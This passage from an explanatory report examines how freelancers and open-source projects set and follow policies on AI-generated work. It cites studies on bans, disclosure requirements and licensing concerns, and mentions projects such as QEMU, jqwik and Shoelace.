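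Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers generally planned to follow AI policies as they understood them, which is some evidence that people don't simply ignore bans. Their interpretations of a policy varied widely unless it clearly prohibited AI. One freelancer said they would "certainly follow the rules if there were any". These were stated intentions about hypothetical jobs, so people might behave differently under deadline pressure.

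The best test would compare the same workplace before and after a ban, including AI use on personal phones, but none of the studies here does this. Until someone does, an approved business account seems the better choice for most ordinary client work, because staff can use AI without hiding it. A ban on AI for particular documents still makes sense where a court order or a client's contract requires it.

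### Open-source projects that refuse AI-generated code

Open-source projects face the licensing side of the same problem because they publish code for others to reuse and often accept contributions from strangers. If a contributor submits code that a model copied from a project with a conflicting licence, everyone who uses the software may inherit the licence conflict.

Most software projects with a written AI policy allow AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% (about 42) forbade it. An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), examined 1,000 popular projects and found 118 policies, of which 22% discouraged AI. The two studies used different samples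 and categories, so the lower figure doesn't show that projects are dropping their bans. In both studies, the researchers found no written policy for most of the projects.

Copyright is a common reason for a ban, but not the only one. *You can contribute if you* (2026) reports that 16 projects cited legal uncertainty over the copyright of AI-generated code, while eight rejected AI on ethical grounds, such as its effects on society and nature. Others wanted to avoid the extra work that poor contributions create for maintainers, the people who run a project. Projects that cited legal uncertainty might change their policies if courts settled the copyright question, but those with ethical objections probably wouldn't.

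The rule on AI for QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, is in the project's documentation on code provenance, or where code comes from (cited in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, 2026). Provenance matters because contributors have to confirm that they have the right to submit their work. They can usually do this if they wrote every line, but if they accepted 50 lines from a model, they may not know whether those lines resemble existing code or which licence would apply.

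*Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected 13 policies and guidelines from 12 projects in data from February 2024. The policy of the testing tool jqwik required contributors to confirm that they had written all of their contribution themselves, because the copyright consequences of training on public code were unclear. When the researchers asked why the project had this rule, its owner called it an "ethical decision due to all its collateral damages". Legal clarity alone might therefore not persuade the project to accept AI.

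Shoelace, a collection of components for websites, refused AI-generated code even if the contributor had altered it. Its maintainer cited ethics and licensing, but admitted that nobody could reasonably enforce the rule. It relies on contributors' honesty, since they can submit AI-generated code without mentioning AI. The rule may still discourage people who hadn't thought about licences, and contributors can't later claim that the project welcomed AI code.

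Many projects ask for disclosure instead. Hora found that 51% of the policies required contributors to say when they had used AI, and 74% required a person to take part in the work, for example by reviewing the code. One of the eight developers who answered a survey by Xiao and colleagues thought disclosure would help with licence compliance, since maintainers would know which code to check. That sample is too small to show what open-source contributors generally think. Disclosure rules also depend on honesty, but unlike a ban, they let contributors say they have used AI without having their code rejected automatically.
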